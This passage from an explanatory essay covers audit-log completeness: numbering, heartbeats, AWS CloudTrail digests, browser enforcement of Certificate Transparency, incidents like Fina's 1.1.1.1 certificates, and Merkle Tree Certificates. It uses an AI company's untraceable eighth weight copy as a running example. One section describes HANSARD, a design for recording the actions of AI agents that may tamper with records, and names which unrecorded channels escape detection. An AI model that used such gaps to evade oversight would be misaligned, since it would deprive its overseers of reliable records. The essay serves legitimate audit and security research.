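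Suppose the access-control program used this scheme on the Tuesday and sent eight messages, one of which the network dropped. The signed block would list eight hashes, so the auditor would know that an eighth message had existed. The auditor could not tell from the hash where the copy went, but would have a reason to ask about it.

Whether a missing record leaves a gap in the numbering depends on when the program assigns the number. If it assigns number 8 when the request arrives and then crashes before writing the record, the next copy gets number 9 and the auditor can see the gap. If it assigns the number only when it writes the record, the next copy gets number 8 and the auditor sees no gap.

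Reboots are another weak point. In the scheme of Kelsey and colleagues, message numbers go back to 1 whenever the machine reboots. The receiver can detect the reboot from a separate session number, although some machines can't keep track of it and always send zero. If the last few messages before a reboot disappear along with the block that lists them, there is no later message number in that session to expose the loss. An intruder who could make the machine reboot might use this to hide the most recent events.

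Numbering also has to match how messages are routed. Kelsey and colleagues allow different kinds of message to go to different receivers. If all the messages share one series of numbers, a receiver that gets only some of them cannot determine whether a missing number belonged to a message meant for it.

### Heartbeats

The auditor can see a gap only when a later number arrives, so the latest record can be missing for some time before anyone notices. Engineers handle this with heartbeats, messages that a program sends at regular intervals even when it has nothing to report. If the access-control program sent a message every minute giving the highest number it had assigned, the auditor would learn of a missing final record within a minute.

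CloudTrail records activity in customers' accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that CloudTrail delivers a signed digest every hour, even when the account has been idle. Each digest lists that hour's log files with their hashes and includes the previous digest's signature, so deleting a digest breaks the chain.

An empty digest indicates only that CloudTrail delivered no log files in that hour. Events that CloudTrail did not observe may still have happened. CloudTrail also groups the files by delivery time rather than event time, and sends an extra digest later if processing delays kept some files out of the original. The guarantee in AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* likewise applies only after delivery, to files that someone changes or deletes.

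Heartbeats help when somebody switches logging off. CloudTrail then sends a final digest, and when logging resumes, it starts a new chain whose first digest has no predecessor. An auditor can see the interruption and ask who caused it, but the digests don't show what happened during it. AWS warns that a service disruption or a mistake in the customer's storage settings can also delay digests, and that the chain may look broken until they arrive. An auditor who treated every missing heartbeat as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms.

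How much these checks would reveal about the eighth copy depends on why its entry is missing. If the logging program crashed, there would probably be a gap in the numbers or in the heartbeats. If an intruder copied the weights by a route that avoids the program, the program would not have numbered that copy, and its heartbeats would have continued all day, each correctly reporting that the program had handled seven copies. If the company itself wanted to hide the copy, it could have changed the program to skip the eighth request, or renumbered the records before signing them.

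Numbering therefore doesn't refute Zhao's argument. It combines the records with an assumption that a certain component numbered everything it saw. This rules out histories in which a numbered record went missing, but not those in which the component never saw the copy or didn't number it honestly.

### Completeness one channel at a time

In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) apply this restriction to their own claims. HANSARD is a design for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents, and it assumes that the suspects may be producing the records. It places recorders at five points that an agent must pass through to act: calling a model, using a tool, messaging another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. The paper calls these recorders witnesses, but they write entries, whereas the witnesses of a transparency log only countersign tree heads.

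Each recorder keeps a separate count for each channel it watches and links its entries in a hash chain. It stores its signing key in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. If an entry goes missing from a channel, the next entry sets off an alarm. Sardianos and colleagues call this guarantee "channel-relative" completeness, meaning that it covers only channels that have a recorder.

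Applying this to the weights would give each recorded path its own series of numbers. If the backup system's records jumped from 1 to 3, the auditor would know that a record was missing and which path to examine. A copy made through an unrecorded path would cause no jump in any series. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that an effect produced through a channel without a recorder "leaves no discontinuity to expose", and conclude that nobody can claim completeness before listing those channels.

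They therefore require the operator to sign and publish a list of channels before the system starts, including any it knows have no recorder. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that the operator never arranged to collect from evidence that has disappeared. The list is useful even though it may be wrong, because the operator can't later pretend it was recording a channel that it had listed as unrecorded. But if the operator forgot to list a channel, the investigator can't find it by studying the numbers from the other channels.

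The design also offers limited protection against a dishonest recorder. Sardianos and colleagues say that one organisation's records are not enough to catch a recorder that colludes with the suspects. At best, the recorder's account will conflict with another organisation's. They have not built the system, and they leave open whether recording all five points would be practical in a busy one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest, as future work, strengthening the recorder by running the gateway that agents use to reach their tools in a trusted execution environment. The processor could then sign a statement identifying the exact program that is running. An outsider could compare this statement with a published version of the program instead of taking the operator's word that the recorder was switched on and unmodified. This would make it harder for a company to skip the eighth request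 on purpose. It would not help if the weights were also stored somewhere reachable without the gateway, because someone could copy them from there while the approved program ran correctly.

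## How browsers force certificates into public logs

A certificate authority, an organisation that issues web certificates, could sign a certificate and leave it out of a log as easily as the AI company left out the eighth copy. Authorities rarely do this with certificates meant for browsers, because browsers reject certificates without evidence of logging.

### What a certificate does

Suppose a customer visits a bank's website over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. The bank's server sends a certificate, a signed file that links the bank's domain name to a public key. The browser checks that the signature leads back to an authority on its built-in list and that the server holds the matching private key. As long as the authority gave the certificate to the right party, the customer is talking to the bank, not to somebody in between.

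Browsers usually trust every authority on the list to issue certificates for any website, as Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* Even if the bank chose its authority carefully, an attacker who breaks into any other one can obtain a certificate in the bank's name. An attacker who can also intercept the customers' traffic can pose as the bank and read whatever they type.

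In 2011, intruders used the signing key of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue hundreds of rogue certificates, including one for Google's domains that attackers used against internet users in Iran. Most browsers responded by rejecting DigiNotar's certificates, as Hicks (2023) recounts in *SoK*, a survey of systems built on transparency logs.

At the time, Google had no public list to check for certificates that others had obtained in its name. Certificate Transparency provides such lists, but they help a domain's owner only if the forged certificate is on one of them.

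### From precertificate to browser

Suppose the bank orders a certificate valid for 90 days. The steps below combine Ayer's outline in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) with details from *Certificate Transparency* (RFC 6962) by Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), the first specification of the system.

1. The authority writes a precertificate, which contains the details of the certificate it is about to issue. It adds a marker called a poison extension, which makes ordinary software refuse the file, and signs the result.
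2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to an authority it accepts.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, or SCT, which is its promise to include the certificate by a deadline.
4. The authority embeds the SCTs in the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the bank.
5. When a customer visits the website, the browser checks the signature on each SCT and counts the valid ones from logs it recognises. If there are too few, it shows an error page instead of the bank's website.

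Precertificates are needed because a log has to sign the certificate's contents, but the certificate has to contain the log's signature, which comes in a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The log therefore signs the contents without any SCTs. To check the signature later, the browser removes the SCTs from the certificate and checks the signature against what remains.

Laurie, Langley and Kasper treat the authority's signature on a precertificate as a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate. They consider signing a precertificate for the bank's domain without the bank's permission to be as serious as issuing the certificate itself. The authority therefore can't excuse a suspicious log entry by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

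A server can also send SCTs separately while it sets up the connection. The site owner can get them without the authority's help by submitting the certificate to the logs. Few servers support this method, so Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* advises authorities to embed the SCTs. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, part of Mozilla's documentation for web developers, most publicly trusted certificates in active use have carried embedded SCTs since June 2021. Embedding requires no work from site owners. A fairly small number of authorities could adopt logging for most of the web, which Stark and colleagues give as one reason for its success.

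Chrome's error page shows the code ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED. If the faulty certificate belongs to a different server that supplies only an image or script, the browser will often just fail to load that item, and the page may look broken without an obvious cause.

None of these steps requires the browser to look at a Merkle tree. Dana Keeler, a Mozilla engineer, explained in the discussion under *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) that Firefox avoids "the complicated Merkle tree stuff" and checks the SCTs as counter-signatures. An SCT is a log's promise to add an entry, and the browser accepts it without checking whether the log added the entry.

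### The rules in force

Chrome, Safari and Firefox now require the same number of embedded SCTs. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs two, and a longer-lived one needs three. The SCTs must come from at least two log operators. The bank's 90-day certificate would need one SCT from each of two operators.

| Browser | Certificates covered | When the present numbers took effect | Enforcement stops if the log list is out of date for |
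|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Publicly trusted, issued after 30 April 2018 | For certificates issued from 15 April 2022 | 70 days |
| Safari | Publicly trusted, issued after 15 October 2018 | For certificates issued from 21 April 2021 | 60 days |
| Firefox | Issued by authorities in Mozilla's programme | On desktop with version 135 (February 2025), on Android with version 145 (November 2025) | 70 days |

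Chrome began enforcing its general rule in late July 2018. At first, Chrome required at least one SCT from a log run by Google. *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced that Chrome would instead require SCTs from logs run by two operators.

Spann and Basile (2018) give Apple's starting date in *Apple Program Updates*, and Clint Wilson (2021) gives its current numbers in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update*. Apple counts at most one SCT from any one log operator for shorter-lived certificates and two for longer-lived ones, so a certificate authority always needs a second operator. Wilson added that Apple would not enforce this cap technically at first, to avoid incompatibilities.

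Ben Wilson confirmed Mozilla's numbers in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025) and explained that Mozilla relies on Chrome's list of recognised logs. According to Ayer, Microsoft's Edge uses that list too. Google's choice of which logs to recognise therefore affects most browsers outside Apple's platforms.

On 11 November, Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025) announced enforcement on phones. Soon afterwards, a user reported in *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent* that Firefox for Android 145 still loaded a test site whose certificate had no SCTs, while the desktop version blocked it. The report was unconfirmed when filed.

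Browsers require more than one SCT partly to guard against collusion. A dishonest log could sign an SCT for a forged certificate and never add the certificate to its tree. When the SCTs come from logs run by two different operators, the forger has to corrupt or break into both. The extra SCTs also let a browser stop trusting a misbehaving log without breaking every website that used it. Chrome counts an SCT that a log issued before being retired, as long as at least one of the certificate's other embedded SCTs comes from a log that Chrome still accepts.

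Enforcement also depends on a current list of logs. A browser that has not updated for months does not recognise new logs and would reject good certificates that relied on them. Chrome and Firefox therefore stop enforcing the rule when their list is more than 70 days old. For Apple devices the limit is 60 days, according to Bailey Basile of Apple, who was replying to Tong (2026) in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple's CT Policy*. After that, the device accepts a certificate with no SCTs if it passes the other checks.

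The rules cover only authorities that browser makers trust by default. If a company installs its own authority on its staff's computers, Firefox does not require SCTs for that authority's certificates, as Keeler confirmed. Administrators can also exempt certain internal websites that use publicly trusted certificates.

#### An obsolete specification that browsers still follow

RFC 9162 has formally replaced RFC 6962, but browsers still follow the older specification. Ayer calls the replacement "dead-on-arrival", partly because it was incompatible with existing software. Both specifications build the tree the same way, so the inclusion and consistency proofs described earlier also work for the logs that browsers recognise.

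Log operators are moving to a new design called static-ct-api, which changes how monitors read a log but not how authorities submit certificates. Ayer found that almost half of the logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 used it. Apple accepts both designs, and gives logs with the older design up to 24 hours to add a certificate and logs with the newer one up to one minute.

In the earlier specification, Laurie, Langley and Kasper wrote that clients, such as browsers, must reject a certificate without a valid SCT. In the later version, Laurie and colleagues let each client decide how much evidence of logging to demand and what to do when it is missing. Both documents are experimental, and a certificate authority that ignored them would face no penalty from their publisher. Authorities face pressure instead from browser makers, who chose to reject unlogged certificates in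 software that billions of people use.

### Why refusal fills the logs

Laurie and colleagues wrote in the opening summary of RFC 9162 that they intended clients to eventually "refuse to honor certificates that do not appear in a log". This would effectively force certificate authorities to log every certificate they issued.

An attacker who breaks into an authority can sign a certificate for the bank's domain. If the attacker keeps it out of the logs, it has no SCTs, and browsers that enforce the rule show customers an error page. If the attacker submits it to logs to obtain SCTs, those browsers will accept it, but the bank can find it in the logs and ask the authority to revoke it. The attacker may still do harm before the bank notices, and the bank may not find the certificate if the logs issue SCTs without publishing it.

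An honest authority logs its certificates because its customers pay for certificates that work in browsers, and unlogged ones don't. Nobody has to watch the authority's signing machine or count its signatures, because browsers check each certificate for evidence that it was logged.

The tree proofs don't force certificates into the logs. As Zhao's argument implies, they would all still be valid if an authority signed a certificate for the bank and never submitted it. Browsers make that certificate useless for deceiving their users, so an attacker has little reason to create it, but browsers don't help anyone find it.

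Inclusion proofs are useful once a log has issued an SCT. After the deadline for adding the certificate, anyone who has seen the SCT can request a proof, and a log that can't supply one has broken its signed promise to include the certificate. This check works only if someone requests the proof, which may not happen.

Browser makers do not forbid unlogged certificates. Under Chrome's policy, issuing one breaks no rule, but the certificate will "simply fail to validate" in versions of Chrome that enforce logging. Ayer notes that some customers want unlogged certificates because they don't need them to work in a browser and would rather not publish the details. A log entry reveals the domain name, which may give away an internal service or an unreleased product. According to the Chromium project's guidance on Certificate Transparency, Chrome doesn't support any method of hiding domain names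 in log entries, because attackers and dishonest authorities could use it to hide certificates too.

The logs do not record everything that authorities sign, because some certificates legitimately stay out of them. Hicks describes Certificate Transparency as transparent about the certificates that logs have accepted, not about all those that authorities have issued. Hicks compares this with Bitcoin, whose public ledger records the transactions that the network accepted. If someone gives a private key to another person offline, the money has in effect changed hands without an entry in the ledger.

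However, the logs can be nearly complete if we count only the publicly trusted certificates that browsers with up-to-date log lists accept. Every such certificate has at least two SCTs, so it will be in a log if even one of the logs that signed them adds it as promised. These certificates also matter most to the bank, because a forged certificate that no browser accepts can't deceive customers who use browsers. A thief can use stolen weights without anyone accepting them, so a company can't narrow its own problem this way.

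### Coverage before and after enforcement

Before Chrome's general rule, logging was mostly voluntary. For *Towards a Complete View of the Certificate Ecosystem* (2016), VanderSloot, Amann and colleagues gathered nearly 17 million valid certificates from eight sources, including public logs, scans of internet addresses, visits to millions of domains and recorded network traffic. The logs contained 90.5% of these certificates, so about 1.6 million were missing.

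The share of certificates missing from the logs varied greatly between authorities. The logs contained every Let's Encrypt certificate in the sample, because Let's Encrypt submitted every certificate it issued. They lacked 29.6% of the certificates from GoDaddy, which did not submit its ordinary certificates. Many of the rest were in the logs only because somebody else had submitted them. Google's web crawler, for example, submitted every certificate it came across.

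A crawler finds websites by following links, so the logs covered some kinds of server better than others. They were missing 4.3% of certificates for names containing "www", but 20.8% of those for "mail" and 50.8% of those for "vpn" (the private gateways employees use to reach a company's network). A crawler also could not submit a certificate until a server was using it, and an attacker who showed a forged certificate to a few chosen victims might never show it to Google.

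VanderSloot and colleagues could count the missing certificates only because they had other records to compare with the logs. Their total left out certificates that none of the eight sources had captured, so the logs' true coverage may have been lower than 90.5%.

Google introduced enforcement in stages to avoid breaking large parts of the web. According to Stark and colleagues, Chrome began in early 2015 with extended validation certificates, for which authorities make additional checks on the owner. If such a certificate lacked SCTs, Chrome stopped displaying the owner's legal name beside the address but still loaded the page. Chrome then required SCTs from particular authorities that had wrongly issued certificates. From September 2017 it let websites opt in to enforcement for their own certificates, and in 2018 it extended the rule to all new certificates.

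Two measurements from 2018 differ widely on how far logging had spread. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) examined network traffic at the University of California, Berkeley, and found at least one SCT in 32.6% of connections, a share that stayed roughly constant after April 2018. Stark and colleagues used data from Chrome users around the world and found that more than 60% of HTTPS traffic supported Certificate Transparency.

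The two studies measured different populations. In about a third of the Berkeley connections, the visiting software did not signal that it could receive SCTs, so much of that traffic may have come from programs other than current browsers. Both studies counted connections, so a popular website had far more weight than an obscure one. Chrome's rule exempted certificates issued before May 2018, which could remain in use without SCTs until they expired. Neither figure therefore measures the share of newly issued certificates that reached a log once the rule applied.

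*How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), a guide for researchers, considered it safe to assume that any certificate a server presents to a browser is in at least one log, because Chrome and Safari, which together had over 90% of the market, both required logging. This is an inference from the browsers' rules rather than a new count, and it depends on log operators adding certificates as promised. Firefox has since adopted the requirement, which strengthens the inference.

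### When browsers refuse certificates that are in a log

Authorities' mistakes show that browsers enforce these rules. In April 2021, two days after Apple's current SCT requirements took effect, someone told the authority GlobalSign that it had issued long-lived certificates with two SCTs instead of three. GlobalSign's *Certificates non-compliant with Apple Certificate Transparency Policy* (2021) reported that connections using them had failed.

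A larger case followed in late 2025. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, usually six months, so operators regularly open new logs. Logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2027 had to be ready by 29 November 2025. Google's two were late reaching "usable" status in Chrome because someone had set a 70-day waiting period instead of a 30-day one. Two logs from the certificate authority DigiCert were missing from Apple's list.

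Many other logs were ready, and Apple and Google both publish lists of the logs that authorities should use, but Ayer found that 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all major browsers would reject. Most had relied on logs that were not yet usable everywhere. For example, a certificate that depended on one of the DigiCert logs would work in Chrome but fail on an iPhone.

Cybertrust Japan's second mistake was that its software discarded some data when copying SCTs into certificates. Logs with the newer design put this data in a field that older logs leave empty. The log's signature covers the field, so the signatures became invalid and browsers ignored those SCTs. Another authority, NAVER, had the same problem because it copied the field in the wrong format. Either authority could have caught its error by checking the signatures before issuing the certificates.

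Ayer's company, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte database of the contents of every log. Ayer searched it for precertificates in the Google and DigiCert logs, then looked for the matching final certificates and tested their SCTs. If there was no final certificate, Ayer counted how many usable logs held the precertificate. If fewer than three logs held it, the certificate could not have enough acceptable SCTs.

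Ayer could find these certificates because their precertificates were in public logs. Browsers refused them anyway, because they check the SCTs that come with a certificate and do not search the logs for it, so a certificate can be in several logs and still be rejected. This kind of error is safer for keeping the logs complete, because it breaks a legitimate website instead of accepting an unlogged certificate.

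When Ayer published the findings on 10 December 2025, only five of the 16 authorities had fixed their systems. The other 11 had issued more faulty certificates within the previous two days, although Ayer had first warned of the problem a week earlier. Authorities normally have to publish a report when they break a browser maker's policy, but because unlogged certificates are allowed, none of the 16 had to explain what went wrong.

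A browser's refusal to load a website also protects only visitors who heed the warning. Stark and colleagues studied how people reacted to these errors in Chrome and found that some clicked through the warning or opened the website in another browser. Switching often avoided the error because Chrome was the only major browser with a broad logging requirement at the time. Safari and Firefox now have similar rules, so visitors who switch to either are more likely to see another error page.

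## Certificates that still go unlogged or unnoticed

An attacker with a forged certificate for the bank can escape notice despite the browsers' rules. A log may take a day or more to publish the certificate, and much of the software that connects to websites never checks for SCTs. The bank may also fail to read the logs. Browser makers are preparing a new kind of certificate that removes the log's delay, but somebody will still have to read the entries.

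### An SCT is only a promise

A log can return an SCT before it has added the certificate to its tree, but it must add the certificate within a period called the maximum merge delay. Laurie and colleagues set no limit on this delay, to leave room for experiments, so browser makers set their own. Apple, for example, allows 24 hours or one minute, depending on the log's design.

A monitor may have to wait twice as long as the merge delay to see a certificate. The log can take the whole delay to add the certificate, then keep showing monitors a tree head that is up to one delay old. If a log with a 24-hour delay gives the attacker an SCT at noon on Monday 2 March 2026, monitors may not see the certificate until noon on Wednesday 4 March.

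| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 March, 12:00 | The log returns the SCT, and the attacker can start using the certificate |
| Tuesday 3 March, 11:59 | The log signs a tree head that still leaves the certificate out |
| Tuesday 3 March, 12:00 | The log adds the certificate and signs a new tree head, just in time |
| Wednesday 4 March, 11:58 | The log still shows monitors Tuesday's 11:59 tree head, which is just under 24 hours old |
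| Wednesday 4 March, 12:00 | That tree head is now too old, so the log has to show one that covers the certificate |

The attacker can use the certificate for almost 48 hours before the bank could find it in this log, without any violation of the log's rules. With a one-minute delay, that time falls to two minutes. In practice the attacker needs SCTs from logs run by two operators, so the bank can find the certificate as soon as either log publishes it.

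Logs sometimes fail to add certificates on time. In November 2016, Google's Aviator log missed its 24-hour deadline by about two hours. Google froze the log at the end of the month, and it has accepted no certificates since.

In June 2021, Ayer reported that DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log had signed a tree head that did not match its entries. A bit had flipped in one certificate's hash, probably because of a hardware fault. The log could no longer prove that the certificate was in the tree, because the certificate's real hash differed from the one used to compute the signed tree head. DigiCert couldn't correct the hash, because the corrected tree would have been inconsistent with tree heads that other people had saved. It had to open a replacement log.

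Both failures were accidents, and people who monitored the logs noticed them. A dishonest log operator would be harder to catch, because they could leave out one forged certificate and publish everything else on time.

### Checking whether logs keep their promises

To catch that log, someone who has received the SCT must request an inclusion proof after the deadline. One request per certificate is enough, even long after the visit to the website. But a browser that sends the request reveals to the log's operator which website its user visited. Laurie and colleagues prefer that the website's server send the proof with its SCTs, which their specification allows. Browsers still follow the older specification, so this option has had little effect.

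Chrome instead checks a small random sample of the SCTs it receives against Google's record of the logs' contents. For each sampled SCT, Chrome sends Google only the beginning of a hash. Google replies with every known hash that begins the same way, and Chrome looks for the full hash among them on the user's computer. If it finds a match, Google has learned only that the user visited one of many possible websites. If there is no match, Chrome may report the certificate and its SCTs, which identifies the website to Google. People who have agreed to share extra security data with Google send the full details of sampled certificates from the start.

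Sampling works well against a log that drops many certificates or a forged certificate that thousands of people encounter. But an attacker who shows one forged certificate to one person for an afternoon has a good chance of avoiding the sample.

### Software that never asks for SCTs

The browsers' rules protect only connections that browsers make. A bank's computers also exchange payment files, deliver mail and download updates over encrypted connections, using programs that have their own rules for accepting certificates. Many of these programs use OpenSSL, a software library for encrypted connections, which checks SCTs only if a programmer turns the check on.

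An attacker who breaks into a certificate authority to intercept the bank's payment files therefore has no reason to log the forged certificate. The payment program accepts it without SCTs, and no monitor sees it. The bank is in the same position as the AI company with the eighth copy, because the forgery is missing from every log and nothing that uses it requires it to be logged.

It is hard to say how much traffic is exposed this way. The Berkeley study counted connections in which the software did not signal that it could receive SCTs. But that signal covers only SCTs that a server sends separately from the certificate, and software that gives the signal may still accept a certificate without SCTs.

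Certificates from private authorities stay out of the public logs by design. Laurie and colleagues require a log to reject any certificate that does not lead back to an authority on the log's list, so that people can't fill the log with junk. A company that runs its own authority therefore usually can't log its certificates publicly, which is one reason for browsers to exempt them from logging.

This exemption covers more than the company's internal websites. Once a computer trusts a private authority, that authority can usually sign a certificate for any website, including the bank's. Some employers use this to inspect their staff's encrypted traffic, and an intruder with administrator rights could install an authority for the same purpose. The bank would find none of these certificates in the public logs.

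Administrators who exempt a website from the logging rule also take a risk. On the computers they manage, the browser will accept a certificate for that website from any publicly trusted authority, even if the certificate has no SCTs. The browser cannot distinguish the company's own unlogged certificate from an attacker's.

### Logged certificates that nobody reads

Even if the attacker logs the forged certificate and the logs publish it on time, the bank still has to find it. The certificate authority might then refuse to revoke it, as Laurie and colleagues point out.

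A monitor should download every new entry in each log it watches and recompute the log's tree to check that it hasn't missed any entries covered by the current tree head. Few domain owners can do this themselves, so most rely on a monitoring service.

In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2019) tested five certificate monitoring services. They compared the services' results with about 3 million certificates for 6,000 websites, collected from 88 public logs. None of the services could guarantee a complete list of a domain's certificates, and for some domains, even the five lists combined were probably incomplete. A domain owner who monitored the logs without a service would have had to process about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day.

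These results don't show how well today's services perform, but the task has grown since then. By June 2025, authorities were issuing around 444,000 certificates an hour, according to the Internet Engineering Task Force draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). That number will rise as certificate lifetimes get shorter, because authorities will have to replace certificates more often.

#### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

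Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in public logs, the first for about a year and a half, but Cloudflare learned of them only on 3 September 2025, from a post on a public mailing list.

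Fina told Cloudflare that it had issued the certificates for internal tests, that somebody had entered the address by mistake, and that the private keys had never left its control. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Someone who had the keys and could intercept a user's traffic might have been able to pose as the service and read or change the user's lookups.

Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, so the danger was mainly to software that used Windows' list of trusted authorities. A logging rule would not have protected software that didn't check SCTs. It also would not have helped if a certificate came with valid SCTs, because an SCT shows that a log has accepted the certificate, not that the owner of the address approved it.

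Cloudflare already offered its customers alerts about new certificates, but in its account of the incident, published the next day, it blamed its own monitoring. Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many names and certificates for its staff to keep up with reviewing alerts by hand, and the alerts were so noisy that it had not turned them on for all of its domains.

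Fina's certificates were in the logs, and any monitor that searched for 1.1.1.1 could have found them. Even with a complete log of weight access, company staff who received thousands of similar entries a day might overlook the entry for the eighth copy for as long as Fina's certificates went unnoticed.

### Certificates that contain their own inclusion proof

Engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys are designing certificates that an authority issues by logging them. Benjamin (2025) introduced the current design in *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)* as a way to make logging part of issuing certificates, instead of adding it afterwards.

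The main motive is that post-quantum signatures, which quantum computers should not be able to forge, are much larger than today's. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, May version of the IETF draft) compares today's signatures, which can be as small as 64 bytes, with 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, one of the post-quantum replacements. A certificate with two SCTs needs at least three signatures, so with ML-DSA-44 every new connection would carry at least 7,260 bytes of them.

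If the bank ordered one of the new certificates, the process would go as follows:

1. The authority checks that the bank controls its domain.
2. It adds an entry for the bank to its own log, which contains only certificates that it has issued. The entry has a hash of the bank's public key in place of the key itself.
3. It signs a tree head for the whole log, and also signs the root of a smaller tree, called a subtree, that covers the newest entries. With these signatures, the authority takes responsibility for every entry underneath.
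4. It sends the new state of the log to outside cosigners. Some are witnesses, which check that the log has only grown. Others, called mirrors, also keep a full copy and make it available to monitors.
5. It gives the bank a certificate made up of the bank's details, an inclusion proof that leads from the bank's entry to the root of the subtree, and signatures on that root from the authority and the cosigners.

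When a customer visits the bank's website, the browser rebuilds the entry from the certificate and hashes it. It then uses the inclusion proof to compute the root, as the auditor did for d3, and checks the signatures on that root. Firefox avoids these Merkle-tree calculations today.

The certificate's serial number gives its position in the log. The browser uses that position to check the proof, so an authority can't move the certificate without invalidating it. If a cosigned log has an entry that the authority won't show anyone, monitors still know the entry's serial number from its position, and browser makers can block that number without knowing what the entry contains.

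One signature can cover thousands of certificates. If an authority issued 4.4 million certificates an hour and signed a new tree head every two seconds, each subtree would contain about 2,500 entries, and an inclusion proof would be 384 bytes.

The authority can also offer a smaller version of the certificate with no signatures. About once an hour, it marks the current size of its log as a landmark. Browser makers check the cosignatures for that landmark and send the matching subtree hashes to browsers in a routine update. The certificate then needs only an inclusion proof to one of those hashes, which at the same rate would be 736 bytes, about a tenth the size of three post-quantum signatures. Browsers that have not received the update need the larger version, so the bank's server should have both.

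These certificates remove the merge delay, because the entry must be in the tree before anyone can construct the proof. The browser also checks inclusion on every connection without querying the log about the website, so Chrome would not have to limit its audits to a sample to avoid revealing which sites people visit.

Under the new design, monitors still have to check the logs, but they have less to download. They currently download most certificates several times because certificate authorities submit each one to several logs. In the new design, each entry is in only one log, and mirrors can prove that their copies are identical. A monitor that ignored IP addresses would still miss a certificate for 1.1.1.1.

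### When the new certificates will arrive

In February 2026, Google set out Chrome's timetable for the new certificates in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*. Chrome and Cloudflare were already testing them on real traffic, with a conventional certificate as a backup for each one. In the first quarter of 2027, Google plans to invite organisations that already run logs accepted by Chrome to start issuing the new certificates publicly. In the third quarter, it plans to open a separate list of trusted authorities, the Chrome Quantum-resistant Root Store, to other organisations. Only authorities that issue the new certificates can join that list.

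Google also set up a list of authorities for testing, which Chrome does not trust by default. Clements (2026) said in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that applications would open in July and that each participant would have to run a mirror as well as an authority. Google asks both to be online at least 99% of the time over any 30-day period and to keep each entry available for at least 14 days after its certificate expires.

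The latest update is Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December. Google is working with authorities to make the certificates available "very early next year", and tests have begun to check whether different organisations' software works together. Most other major browser makers have also announced support.

Certificate authorities are also preparing to issue the certificates. Cloudflare aims to be ready by the end of March 2027 and has moved the end of its whole post-quantum transition from 2029 to 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has awarded Let's Encrypt a contract worth more than €1 million to develop its own authority for them by the end of 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026).

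Conventional certificates will remain in use after the new ones arrive. Google plans to run its two lists of authorities side by side, so an attacker could still forge a conventional certificate for a bank that had switched. The attacker would need SCTs for it, and the merge delay would still apply. In the third quarter of 2027, Google plans to let websites avoid this risk by telling Chrome to accept only quantum-resistant certificates for them.

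From 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject any conventional certificate that depends on an authority's P-256 key, a common type. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, used the public logs to estimate that this rule affects about 23% of unexpired certificates, close to Google's own figure of 25%. Private authorities are exempt from this rule too.

### Could an authority still issue a certificate in secret?

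Nobody can make one of the new certificates without a tree, because the inclusion proof has to lead to a root, but the tree doesn't have to be public. Google's claim in its February announcement that it is "impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree" is therefore only partly true.

Suppose a dishonest authority makes a private copy of its log and adds an entry for the bank's domain with the attacker's key. It signs the new root, shows it to no one else, and builds a certificate from it. The inclusion proof and the authority's signature are both valid. No monitor can find the entry, because the authority never published that version of the log.

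Benjamin and colleagues claim less than Google does. In their section on transparency, they acknowledge that the design does not prevent an authority from issuing an unauthorised certificate. They say browsers will reject the certificate unless monitors can see it, which is roughly what Certificate Transparency already offers. This requires browsers to insist on signatures from cosigners as well as from the authority.

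The protection depends on which cosigners a program requires, as the table shows.

| What the authority does | Program that requires a mirror | Program that requires only a witness | Program that checks only the authority's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a private tree and shows it to no cosigner | Rejects the certificate | Rejects the certificate | Accepts it, and monitors see nothing |
| Adds the entry to its log but refuses to publish it | Rejects it, because no mirror could copy the entry | May accept it, but monitors can see that an entry is missing | Accepts it |
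| Shows different trees to different cosigners | May accept it, but monitors can find the entry in a mirror | May accept it, but monitors can see that the trees differ | Accepts it |

All of this assumes that the cosigners are honest. In Chrome's tests, a certificate with signatures needs at least two, one from the authority and one from a recognised mirror, and Clements says that the same rule will apply to production certificates. A dishonest authority would need the help of one dishonest mirror, so the rule achieves little unless the mirror is independent of the authority. Apple appears to be stricter, since its policy includes a three-cosignature rule, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

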